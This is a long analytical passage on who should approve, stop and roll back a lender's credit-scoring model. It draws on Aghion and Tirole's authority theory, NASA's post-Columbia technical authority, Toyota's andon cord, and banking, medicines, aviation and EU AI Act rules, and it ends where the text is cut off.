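In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) divide the work between a person who estimates something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will repay, and a person who acts on the estimate. They give the choice of fairness measure to the second person, the decision-maker, because a prediction affects people only when someone uses it. The same estimates can lead to fair or unfair lending, depending on how the decision-maker uses them.

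Their example is a bank. Suppose it gains G when a borrower repays, loses L when one defaults, and could earn A by using the money elsewhere. It profits from lending to someone with repayment probability p if

p × G − (1 − p) × L > A, or equivalently p > (L + A) ÷ (G + L).

With G = $1,000, L = $4,000 and A = $100, the cut-off is 82%. If competition forces the bank to charge less interest and G falls to $800, the cut-off rises to 85%, which can change the gap between groups even if the prediction model stays the same. A developer who doesn't know these amounts can't set the cut-off or judge whether it is fair.

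The decision-maker must therefore decide which groups to compare, which measure to use, and how much profit to give up for fairness. Scantamburlo and colleagues think a developer would find these questions hard or impossible to answer because they would lack both context and competence in moral matters.

The decision-maker can't answer these questions alone either. She has to tell the developer what to predict and which groups matter. In return, besides the model and its overall accuracy, the developer should give her a calibration function and a baseline distribution for each group. The calibration function converts scores into actual chances of repayment, and the baseline distribution describes how the group's members spread over the range from 0% to 100%. If a score of 90 means a 90% chance of repayment in the larger group and 86% in the smaller one, a lender who uses a single cut-off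 score will accept different risks from each. Without the distributions, the head of lending can't tell how many more people a lower cut-off would admit.

This division is less clear in practice. When developers build fairness into the training, as the AT&T team did, the decision-maker has to specify the measure and the decision rule beforehand and can't freely change the rule afterwards. In American lending, where many firms let only their fairness testers see data on race, a validator would have to supply the figures for each group. The paper's argument is also theoretical, and it doesn't test whether firms that divide the work this way treat people more fairly. Its decision-maker picks the fairness constraint but may also profit from a loose one.

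### Formal and real authority

Even if the lender gives the head of lending the right to decide, the data scientists may still decide everything. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager with formal authority can reject any proposal, but she does better to approve it if she knows much less than the person proposing it and their aims are not too far apart.

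Their theory has a manager and an expert who choose among several projects that look identical at first. At the lender, these would be candidate models with different inputs and cut-offs. Some choices are bad enough that a person who knows nothing prefers to choose none. The manager and the expert each investigate, and each learns either everything or nothing:

- E is the probability that the manager becomes informed.
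- e is the probability that the expert does.
- B is what the manager's best choice is worth to her.
- a is the probability that the expert's preferred choice is also hers. In the simplest version, it is otherwise worth nothing to her.

If the manager keeps formal authority, she makes her best choice when informed and otherwise approves whatever the expert proposes. Before the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

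EB + (1 − E)eaB.

If she delegates, an informed expert makes his preferred choice. If only she is informed, he follows her suggestion. She can then expect

eaB + (1 − e)EB.

Suppose the head of lending rarely has time to study models, so E = 0.2, while the expert nearly always understands them, so e = 0.9. Let a = 0.7 and B = 100. Keeping authority is worth 20 + 50.4 = 70.4 to her, and delegating is worth 63 + 2 = 65. She should keep authority, but the expert in effect makes 72% of the decisions, because that is how often he is informed and she isn't. She makes 20%, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to choose.

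Her formal authority therefore matters less than it seems. It changes the outcome only when both are informed (18% of decisions) and want different things (30% of those). These cases make up 5.4% of all decisions, which accounts for the whole difference between 70.4 and 65.

Keeping authority can also do harm, because an expert who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. If e drops from 0.9 to 0.7, keeping authority yields only 20 + 39.2 = 59.2, which is less than delegation yields. The two arrangements yield the same when e is about 0.8.

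A fall to 0.7 assumes an expert who is easily discouraged. In the theory, the expert's reward for finding things out is proportional to 1 − E if the manager keeps authority and to 1 − aE if she delegates, assuming her best choice suits him as often as his suits her. Here the figures are 0.80 and 0.86, a small difference. If the manager were informed 60% of the time, they would be 0.40 and 0.58, and discouragement would be a more serious worry.

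A more knowledgeable manager can still be worth having. If the head of lending learned enough about models to raise E from 0.2 to 0.5, and the expert worked as hard as before, keeping authority would be worth 81.5. She would gain more from this than from choosing correctly between keeping authority and delegating it, but the gain disappears if her interference cuts e to about 0.58.

Fear of interference can also make the expert share less. Suppose he has a suspicion about one input that would help his superior investigate. In the theory, he gains by telling her only if her best choice is more likely to suit him than he is to find his own best choice. Here the first probability is 0.7 and the second is 0.9, so he doesn't tell her. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior can limit such problems by building a reputation for overruling people only on important matters.

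They also find that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely the superior is to approve a proposal without checking it. A head of lending who has an hour to decide on a rollback will probably do what the engineers suggest, so the lender loses little by letting a technical person order the rollback directly.

They also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate may start a project without approval but the superior can stop it later, at a cost. The superior then stops the project only if letting it continue would cost more than stopping it. A lender that lets retrained models go live automatically has a similar arrangement. If a rollback costs $30,000, a manager who thinks only of the lender's money will tolerate any fault that costs the lender less than that.

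### What the theory leaves out

The theory includes payoffs only for the manager and the expert. If their chosen model wrongly refused 16 applicants a week, at $5,000 of harm each, it would do $80,000 of harm a week, but the figures of 70.4 and 65 would stay the same. Agreement between the manager and the expert counts as an advantage in the theory, since a higher a raises her payoff, but it can be dangerous for applicants, because if both want a launch, neither has a reason to look for the fault. Aghion and Tirole mention outsiders only in a remark on legal liability, where they report growing support for holding superiors more responsible when they supervise few activities and so could have kept real control.

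The theory also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. That is roughly true when deciding whether to release a model, but false when deciding whether to roll one back, because a faulty model keeps refusing people while it is live. It also assumes that a manager knows when she is ignorant, but a real manager may have read a misleading report and feel well informed.

These omissions weaken the case for giving either person all the power. The lender can instead require both to agree, let one block the other, or use different rules for starting and stopping a model.

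### Joint sign-off and vetoes

Suppose the lender reviews 100 candidate models, and 20 have a serious fault. Each reviewer misses a fault 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound model 10% of the time, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Signatures required | Faulty models released | Sound models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Two | 1.8 | 15.2 |
| Three | 0.5 | 21.7 |

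Requiring a second signature blocks about four more faulty models and about seven more sound ones. Requiring a third blocks only one more faulty model and six or seven more sound ones. The third is worth requiring only if releasing a faulty model does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, which may be true for a model that reads head scans but probably isn't for a shopping site's recommendations.

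A second signature may not catch any more faults if each reviewer relies on the other. If sharing the job made each of them miss 55% of faults instead of 30%, about 30% would still get past both, as many as one careful reviewer would miss alone. Aghion and Tirole find a similar effect when several superiors share the benefit of checking a subordinate. Each has less reason to check, and under some assumptions about the effort checking takes, the chance that at least one of them becomes informed goes down.

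The lender can reduce this temptation by having the two people sign for different things. A validator could sign that the evidence is sound, and the head of lending could sign that the model is acceptable for use. Neither could then assume that the other had done the work, but the lender would lose some double-checking.

If the expert has a veto, they can block a release but can't force one, so the manager still chooses, but only among models the expert considers sound. This protects against a manager who doesn't understand the evidence. It also gives the expert bargaining power, because they can withhold approval to win an argument about staff or budgets. The lender could require written reasons and limit the veto to stated grounds, for example that the test data don't resemble current applicants.

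Both arrangements can end in deadlock, so someone must have the authority to settle the disagreement. If the live model refuses five good borrowers a week whom the candidate model would approve, it will refuse 40 of them during an eight-week argument.

### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA has tried several answers to this problem. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that could have provided the evidence. The board thought an organisation doing such risky work should require proof of safety instead.

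The board found that NASA's practice did not match its claim that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. Safety staff had often accepted critical risks without adequate analysis. Of 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle, 3,233 had waivers, or permission to fly without meeting a requirement.

The board blamed much of this on making the same managers responsible for cost, schedule and safety. The journalist Graham Warwick quotes one of its members, Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* included an independent technical authority that would set standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility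 for cost or schedule.

In 2002, a task force suggested that an independent safety office should hold one of "three keys" to a launch, alongside NASA and its main contractor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this solution imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt preparations or intervene after launch. At the lender, such a body would have power over both release and rollback.

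The board's examples were successful programmes with a similar separation of powers. One of them, the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. We can't tell from that record how much the separation contributed, because the programme also trained people relentlessly, encouraged minority opinions, and kept its director for at least eight years. The board warned that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex and are not always the best choice.

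In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, voted "no go" on a flight of the shuttle Discovery. They feared foam from 37 small ramps on the fuel tank might break off and damage the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that both men signed the flight certificate but crossed out the words of agreement and wrote in their objections. Neither appealed, because the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue flight arrived. O'Connor had voted no partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin.

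In SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), Wayne Hale, the manager of the shuttle programme, explains that he favoured flying but had rated the risk too high for a programme manager to accept alone. Another official at the briefing said that the engineers had disagreed among themselves, so a rule of following the engineers would not have settled whether to fly.

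*NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* (Kelly, 2006) quotes Griffin rejecting a rule of unanimity. Under such a rule, he said, "We just make sure that no one is unhappy." In his view, advisers give advice, and the administrator makes the decision and then explains it so that others can find flaws in it.

Discovery flew in July and its crew came home safely, though one good outcome can't show that the risk was acceptable. The launch went ahead despite the two objections, but they forced the head of the agency to make the decision himself and defend it in public. A lender could give a validator's objection the same effect.

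It shouldn't copy everything, however. Griffin accepted a risk to the shuttle programme, and said he would have had to think harder about flying without a refuge for the crew. The astronauts also publicly supported the launch. Loan applicants have no such refuge and no say in the decision. A senior executive can reasonably overrule a validator when the lender would bear the loss, for example from extra defaults. When applicants would bear it, the validator's objection should stand until someone answers it with evidence.

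NASA still separates the two kinds of authority. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, describe technical authorities for engineering, safety and health that run parallel to programme management and guide formal dissents through the agency. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* require these authorities to settle differences among themselves before they give a programme a binding direction. The FAQs also require a single responsible individual, on the principle that "no one is really responsible" otherwise.

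Independent technical authorities were already in place when Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the space station in 2024, but they did not prevent serious trouble with the flight. Michigan Public (2026) reports that NASA has put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, although the crew survived. According to Scientific American, NASA's current administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership".

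### Making it easier to stop than to start

Toyota's factories let any worker on an assembly line call for a stop. According to the company's description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker who notices something wrong pulls a rope or pushes a button. A numbered lamp lights up, and a supervisor hurries over to help. The line keeps moving until the end of the current job and stops there if they haven't solved the problem. Toyota UK's *Andon*, named after the signal lamp, confirms that the pull first alerts the team leader and that the line stops only if the problem isn't solved in the time allowed. Toyota explains that machines on the line can also detect faults and stop by themselves.

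Pulling the rope reverses the usual default, so the line stops unless someone resolves the problem in time. The person who pulls it doesn't need to know what caused the problem or have authority over the factory.

Requiring two signatures also suits a release better than a rollback, because either signer's absence can delay the decision. Suppose the lender can reach the head of lending within a day 80% of the time, and the validator equally often, and their absences are unrelated. The lender can then order a rollback within a day 64% of the time if both must approve it, and 96% of the time if either can order it alone.

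Letting more people stop the model also leads to more needless stops. If five people can each stop it, and each has a 2% chance of doing so wrongly in any week, the lender can expect about 5.2 needless rollbacks a year. At $30,000 each, they cost $156,000. A delay like Toyota's could reduce this. If someone has a day to investigate before the model stops, and can dismiss four in five of the false alarms in that time, needless rollbacks fall to about one a year. By comparison, reverting at the start of a two-week inquiry prevents $160,000 of harm if the fault is real.

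A rule that makes it easy to stop a model also favours whatever the model replaced, which may be less fair. In a hospital, withdrawing a tool that detects bleeding could delay treatment. The rule therefore works only if the fallback is reasonably safe.

The opposite danger is that nobody pulls the rope. A Lean Blog post points out that when a worker pulls it, a lamp lights up at once, a supervisor comes over and the worker is identified with the interruption. If the worker keeps quiet, the consequences come later and fall on someone else. The supervisor's reaction is therefore what matters, especially when the worker has been wrong twice in a row. The post, by a management consultant, suggests asking whether anyone has used the power in the past month and what happened to them afterwards. The argument rests on experience, not measurements, but it fits the Columbia investigators' finding that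 a universal right to stop existed mainly in briefings.

A loan officer cannot see a gap between groups in a single file the way a worker on a car line can often see a badly fitted door. A rollback can also last weeks, while a false stop at a factory may last minutes. The lender should therefore let many people raise an alert that someone must answer, but let only a few order a rollback.

### One division for the lender

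The lender could combine these ideas as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness measure, limit and cut-off | Head of lending | In writing, before she sees the candidate's results |
| Release | Head of lending and lead validator | Both must sign |
| Alert | Any employee | The validator must answer within one working day |
| Rollback | Head of lending or lead validator | Either can order it alone |
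| Return to live use after a rollback | Head of lending and lead validator | Both must sign again |
| Deadlock over a release | Chief risk officer | Within five working days |

The head of lending is the accountable owner. She can halt the business and must answer for how much profit the lender gives up for fairness. The lead validator supplies the machine-learning expertise, reports to the chief risk officer, and earns nothing extra from a launch. If the two can't agree, the chief risk officer may overrule the validator's objection only when the lender would bear the loss. If the validator doesn't answer an alert in time, the engineers restore the old version.

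Suppose that on a Monday a developer notices that the smaller group's approval rate is 42% against 50%, and that the supplier of credit records has just changed its file format. The developer raises an alert. By Tuesday the validator has confirmed that incomes are still correct but estimates a 30% chance of a fault elsewhere. A rollback is worthwhile at 19% or above, so the validator orders one. The head of lending objects because she will miss her monthly target, but she can't cancel the order alone.

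After two weeks, the inquiry traces the gap to an advertising campaign that attracted people with short credit histories, and finds nothing wrong with the inputs. The rollback was unnecessary and cost $30,000, but it was a sensible decision given Tuesday's evidence, and the lender should tell the developer and the validator that.

The head of lending decides the remaining question, whether a short credit history is a good enough reason to refuse these applicants. The validator can show her how many more people a different cut-off would admit and how many would default, but can't veto her decision, because the evidence is sound.

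The lender should still check that the head of lending is really deciding. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a superior overrules a subordinate, while allowing for proposals the subordinate never made because they would have been rejected. They also suggest looking at whom people in the organisation try to win over. If the head of lending has signed 40 releases without questioning any, and everyone who wants a model approved goes to the validator, the validator has the real authority.

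This division protects applicants better against a technical fault than against a bad policy. Once the model works as intended, the person who decides whether its results are fair has a bonus that depends on lending. Only her superiors and the law can stop her from accepting too large a gap between groups of applicants.

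## What rules in banking, medicines, aviation and AI require

Regulators can limit someone like the head of lending by specifying what the person in charge of a release must know and what they must have the authority to order. The rules on both points differ greatly between industries, and some aren't binding.

### American banks

From 2011 to 2026, American banks' main guide to managing models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance centres on effective challenge of models, which in the agencies' view depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. Critics have better incentives if they didn't build the model and if their pay rewards good criticism. They need modelling skills and should also know the business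 that uses the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, rank and support from above. A bank can show that its validators have influence by pointing to models it changed because of their findings.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, which keeps the idea of effective challenge almost intact. The Federal Reserve says challengers need all three of these qualities: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

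Much of the detail about who holds which powers has gone, however.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Has "ultimate accountability" for a model's use and performance | No such role; banks should make clear who does what |
| Power to stop | Control staff should be able to restrict a model's use | Not assigned to anyone in particular |
| Serious faults | No use, or use only under very tight constraints, until the bank fixes them | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |
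| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Model risk | Potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to reputation | Potential for "adverse financial consequences" |

The agencies justify the change by saying that a practice that suits one bank may not suit another. That is a fair point about yearly reviews, which may be too rare for one model and wasteful for another. It is a weaker reason for dropping the power to restrict a model, since a bank of any size may need someone with that power.

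The 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and OCC also warned that business managers are less likely to question a model whose results favour them, and may think a model is low-risk because its results look good for the bank. A head of lending would probably notice quickly if a new model cut her approvals by a tenth, but if it raised them by a tenth, she would have less reason to ask why it approves one group less often. SR 26-2 still encourages managers to question unexpected results, but it omits this warning.

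The narrower definition of model risk could matter even more to applicants. The agencies don't specify whose finances they mean, but their examples are a bank's own losses, accounting errors and poor decisions. Suppose again that a fault causes 16 wrongful refusals a week and each does the applicant $5,000 of harm, a total of $80,000. In the earlier cut-off calculation, the lender gained $1,000 from a borrower who repaid, or $100 from using the money elsewhere, so it loses $900 for each good borrower it refuses. The 16 refusals therefore cost it $14,400, less than a fifth of what the applicants lose. A risk officer who looked only at the lender's finances could reasonably rank the fault as minor.

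Under the old definition, a bank at least had to consider how unfair lending might look to the public. That reason to attend to fairness had already weakened in June 2025, when the Federal Reserve announced that it was dropping reputational risk from its bank examinations. A note about the change now appears on the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin on the new guidance, also withdraws a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models. Discrimination in lending remains illegal under separate fair-lending laws.

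SR 26-2 also constrains banks only weakly, because they can depart from it without supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The lender in the running example is probably far below that threshold, since it approves about 56,000 loans a year, or about $560 million of lending at $10,000 each.

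### Exceptions in the American guidance

Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model earlier. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and add controls, such as a limit on its use or closer monitoring. SR 11-7 also allowed early use, for example when a bank had too little data to validate a new model, but it treated permission to skip normal validation as temporary and subject to safeguards such as a deadline for completing it. The new guidance mentions no deadline and doesn't specify who decides that a need is urgent.

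This exception is useful for a rollback. If the lender finds a fault and its only fallback is a model that nobody has validated recently, waiting for a full review could do more harm than switching at once. The exception is easier to abuse for a release, because the head of lending could call a missed quarterly target urgent. The lender can prevent this by letting only the validator or chief risk officer approve early use, and by making the approval expire after, say, 30 days.

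SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. The principles apply to the lender's credit model, which is conventional, but not to a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. If a language model summarised bank statements and a conventional model scored the summaries, the principles would apply only to the scoring model. According to the OCC, the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

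The guidance also excludes rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A simple limit on debt relative to income could be one such rule. If the lender used it as the fallback, it could replace the model for all 2,200 decisions a week without any review under the guidance, even though it might disadvantage the smaller group more than the model did.

### Canada and Britain

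Under Canada's Guideline E-23, which applies from May 2027, a reviewer who is independent of the developers examines a model and makes a recommendation, and a separate approver then decides whether the bank may use it. Riskier models should have approvers with more authority.

OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, doesn't give the reviewer a veto. A bank can approve a model despite known weaknesses if it has safeguards to compensate for them, or if the people involved with the model justify using it anyway. A committee at the lender could therefore overrule a validator who found an unexplained gap between groups. The lender could still require the validator's signature, because the guideline doesn't forbid stricter arrangements.

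E-23 is clearer than the American guidance about what happens after release. Approval covers a model's continued use as well as its first use, and a breach of its performance limits should prompt a new review. Banks should also have contingency plans for a model that deteriorates or fails, including whom to alert. OSFI asks model owners to consider whether an AI model could produce biased outcomes, but it too defines model risk by the potential financial impact on the institution, including damage to its reputation.

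Britain goes further by making an individual accountable to the regulator. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, published *SS1/23* (2023), which sets out how banks should manage models of every kind. It has applied since May 2024, but only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

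Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, each bank should give overall responsibility for model risk to the most senior person responsible for the risks its models create. Banks that responded to the PRA's consultation agreed that this would probably be the chief risk officer, according to Better Regulation's copy of the policy statement. The role requires seniority rather than modelling skill. The PRA expects technical expertise from validators, who also need to know the business and have enough standing to take their concerns to the board.

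The senior manager is accountable for the bank's system for managing models but doesn't decide on each one. Model owners are responsible for monitoring individual models and getting them validated. Validators recommend whether to approve a model, and an individual or committee decides. This division is sensible because a chief risk officer with 500 models couldn't examine each one properly, but it means the person with the greatest personal exposure may never have seen the model that causes a problem.

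### Personal liability at British banks

The PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) explains when a senior manager can be guilty of misconduct because of something the bank did. The bank must have broken a relevant requirement in an activity for which the manager was responsible. The manager must have failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or end the breach. The burden of proof is on the PRA.

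If two people share one senior post, each is accountable for all of it, though the PRA may consider how they divided the work when judging whether each took reasonable steps. Members of a committee also answer for their own contributions to its decisions, as far as these fall within their responsibilities. This partly solves the problem of many hands, because a manager can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that the whole committee voted for the release.

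The duty to take reasonable steps protects a careful person who turns out to be wrong. Suppose the chief risk officer made sure that a validator tested the lender's model for each group, read the report, and followed up every warning. If the model then failed for a reason nobody could have foreseen, the officer would have a good defence. An officer who signed without asking for results by group would not have that defence.

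In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, which failed at once. According to the PRA, the failure disrupted branch, telephone, online and mobile banking for many of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December.

TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had assured the board that the main supplier was ready, without making sure that the bank had enough evidence. The PRA fined him £81,620 under a related rule on senior managers' conduct, after a 30% discount for settling. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines.

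A lender that buys its credit model could make the same mistake by accepting the vendor's word that the model treats groups fairly. But successful cases against senior managers for breaching the conduct rules are rare. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* describes a later fine as only the third such case since 2016. The small number could mean either that the threat works or that managers have little to fear.

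Britain's financial regulators don't plan separate rules for AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. They think the existing rules on senior managers and models already apply to it.

### The scientist who certifies each batch of medicine

European medicines law puts far more weight on the knowledge of the person who approves a release. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies that each batch (the quantity of a medicine made in one production run) meets the legal requirements before the company sells it.

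The directive normally requires this person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical technology or biology. The course must cover listed subjects ranging from applied physics to toxicology. The person also needs at least two years of practical experience with an authorised manufacturer, including work on testing medicines, though a longer degree can shorten this period.

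The company can't lawfully sell a batch without the Qualified Person's certificate, so the Qualified Person can block a sale without controlling the company's budget. A sales director who wants to ship a doubtful batch can argue for it but can't sign the certificate in their place. If a Qualified Person neglects the job, national authorities can take disciplinary or administrative action and may suspend them during the case.

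In the EU, the person who coordinates a medicine's recall can be someone other than the Qualified Person, who approves it for release. The EU's manufacturing guide says a company must appoint someone to coordinate recalls, who should normally be independent of the sales department. If that person isn't the Qualified Person, the Qualified Person must still know about the recall.

The lender could copy this arrangement by requiring a validator with a degree in statistics and two years of experience to certify each model version. But the validator couldn't rely on an earlier approval, as a Qualified Person can. Regulators have already approved the medicine and its specification, including what it must contain and how pure it must be. The Qualified Person checks whether a batch conforms, and doesn't have to decide whether the medicine's benefits justify its side effects.

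The lender's model has no approved specification unless the lender writes one. If the head of lending sets the fairness measure and limit in advance, the validator can certify that a version meets them. Otherwise the validator must also choose them, which is a value judgement that a statistics degree doesn't prepare anyone to make. Even with a specification, the certificate would prove less than one for a batch of medicine. Tablets from a well-mixed batch are much alike, so testing a sample gives good evidence about the rest, but next month's loan applicants may differ from those in the test.

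### The manager who controls the money

European aviation law requires an airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the airline can finance all its activities and carry them out according to the rules. A maintenance company's accountable manager must similarly have "corporate authority" over the resources for the work, but needs only a basic understanding of the regulations and doesn't have to be an engineer.

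It makes sense for an airline's accountable manager to control spending, because safety often costs money. An engineer may know that an aircraft needs a new part but lack the authority to buy it, hire staff to fit it, or cancel the next day's flights. An accountable manager who refuses to pay can't blame a lack of authority. If an airline has no accountable manager, regulators issue a finding of the most serious level, and the airline can lose its operating certificate.

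As well as an accountable manager, the company must name managers with the knowledge and experience to make technical judgements in areas such as maintenance. After maintenance, authorised certifying staff sign a certificate before the aircraft flies again. To certify work on whole aircraft, they generally need a licence, which requires examinations and practical experience. They must not sign if they know of a fault that endangers flight safety.

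Aviation thus separates two jobs that the phrase "accountable owner" can confuse. One person makes sure that the organisation has the money to operate safely, and another decides whether a particular aircraft is fit to fly. At the lender, the first would pay for validators, a working fallback and 18 underwriters if the model had to stop, since even a well-qualified validator can do little during a rollback without a working fallback. The second would sign off a model version.

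The lender's case is harder in one respect, because a lender can profit from a model that treats some applicants unfairly, while an airline's managers and passengers both lose if an aircraft crashes. Giving more power to the person who controls the money protects applicants only if that person is also held accountable for harm to them.

### The EU AI Act

If the lender operates in the EU, the EU AI Act applies directly to its model, because the Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

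Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

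Most of these abilities apply to single outputs, but the last can halt a whole model. Halting a model doesn't guarantee a good fallback. For example, a credit model that stops safely still leaves 2,200 applicants a week waiting for an answer.

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring that the same person have both expertise and power. But the Act doesn't define competence by a degree or an examination, or specify how much authority is necessary. For example, a loan officer may have the authority to override one score but not to withdraw the model.

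Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. This duty falls on the company, so the lender still has to decide which employee can order the suspension. The Act treats banks as meeting the duty to monitor a system if they follow the governance rules in financial law, so the question of who decides again depends on banking supervisors.

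Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Keeping the model running during a two-week inquiry would therefore be hard to justify. Restoring an older version would count as a correction only if that version complied with the rules. A lender whose old model had the same fault would have to fix the fault, use another fallback or stop using the model.

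To release a system, the provider must draw up a declaration that it meets the requirements, giving the signatory's name and function. The Act sets no qualification for the signatory. For credit scoring, the provider can assess the system itself, without an outside body. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they fall on the provider or deployer, not on an employee who signed the declaration or oversaw the system.

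These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. A private company's system already in use by the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives the lender a reason to keep an old model running even if a new one would be fairer.

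### US federal agencies

The American government has stricter rules for its own AI than for banks' models. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

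If a high-impact use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must safely discontinue it. The agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but only with a written finding that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and can revoke them.

This reverses the usual default after release, because a system without the safeguards must stop unless a named official justifies keeping it. If the lender followed the same rule, a model with no current fairness test would go out of use on a set date unless the head of lending justified an extension in writing.

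The rule is more useful for finding missing safeguards than bad judgement. An agency could complete every test, find a disparity ratio of 0.84 and still have to decide whether that was acceptable. The rule's word "safely" also matters, because abruptly stopping a system that processes benefits could leave people without money.

### How the roles compare

The division suggested for the lender would fit most of these rules, with some changes. A British bank would make its chief risk officer, not the head of lending, accountable to the regulator for model risk as a whole. The validator's right to block a release goes beyond Canada's guideline, under which the reviewer only makes recommendations, and is closer to the Qualified Person's certificate. The validator's right to order a rollback without anyone else's approval would help a European lender suspend a model quickly, as the AI Act requires.

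None of the rules requires one person to have both a specified technical qualification and control over the business. Medicines law sets the most exact requirements for knowledge, but the person who meets them only certifies products against a specification. In aviation, where the law defines authority most exactly, someone else provides the technical signature.

| Role | Required knowledge | Power to approve | Power to stop | Personal liability |
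|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator at a US bank (SR 26-2) | Enough expertise to challenge a model | Not specified | Enough influence to get a model changed | None in the guidance |
| Model approver in Canada (E-23) | No set qualification | Yes, alone or as a committee | Decides whether use may continue | None in the guideline |
| Accountable senior manager at a UK bank (SS1/23) | Skills for a senior post, but no modelling qualification | Oversees the system in which others approve | Can act when model risk exceeds the board's limits | Possible fine for failing to take reasonable steps |
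| Qualified Person (EU medicines) | Listed university subjects and practical experience | Certifies every batch | Can withhold a certificate; someone else may run a recall | Disciplinary action, possibly suspension |
| Accountable manager (EU aviation) | Basic understanding of the rules, for maintenance companies | Funds the work; certifying staff release the aircraft | Can halt operations through control of money and staff | Depends on national law |
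| Overseer at a deployer (EU AI Act) | Competence and training, not defined further | None specified | Can interrupt the system; the company must suspend risky use | None in the Act; the company pays fines |
| Chief AI Officer (US federal agency) | No set degree or examination | Can waive a safeguard in writing | Can revoke a waiver; the agency must then comply or stop | None in the memorandum |

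## Who decides in practice: studies and cases of withdrawal

US law has forbidden lenders to discriminate for about fifty years, and lenders have used scoring systems for most of that time, so they have had longer than almost anyone to work out who should decide about an unfair model. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people in the field and reported in June 2026 that the staff who test a model for unfairness usually only advise, while a business executive decides.

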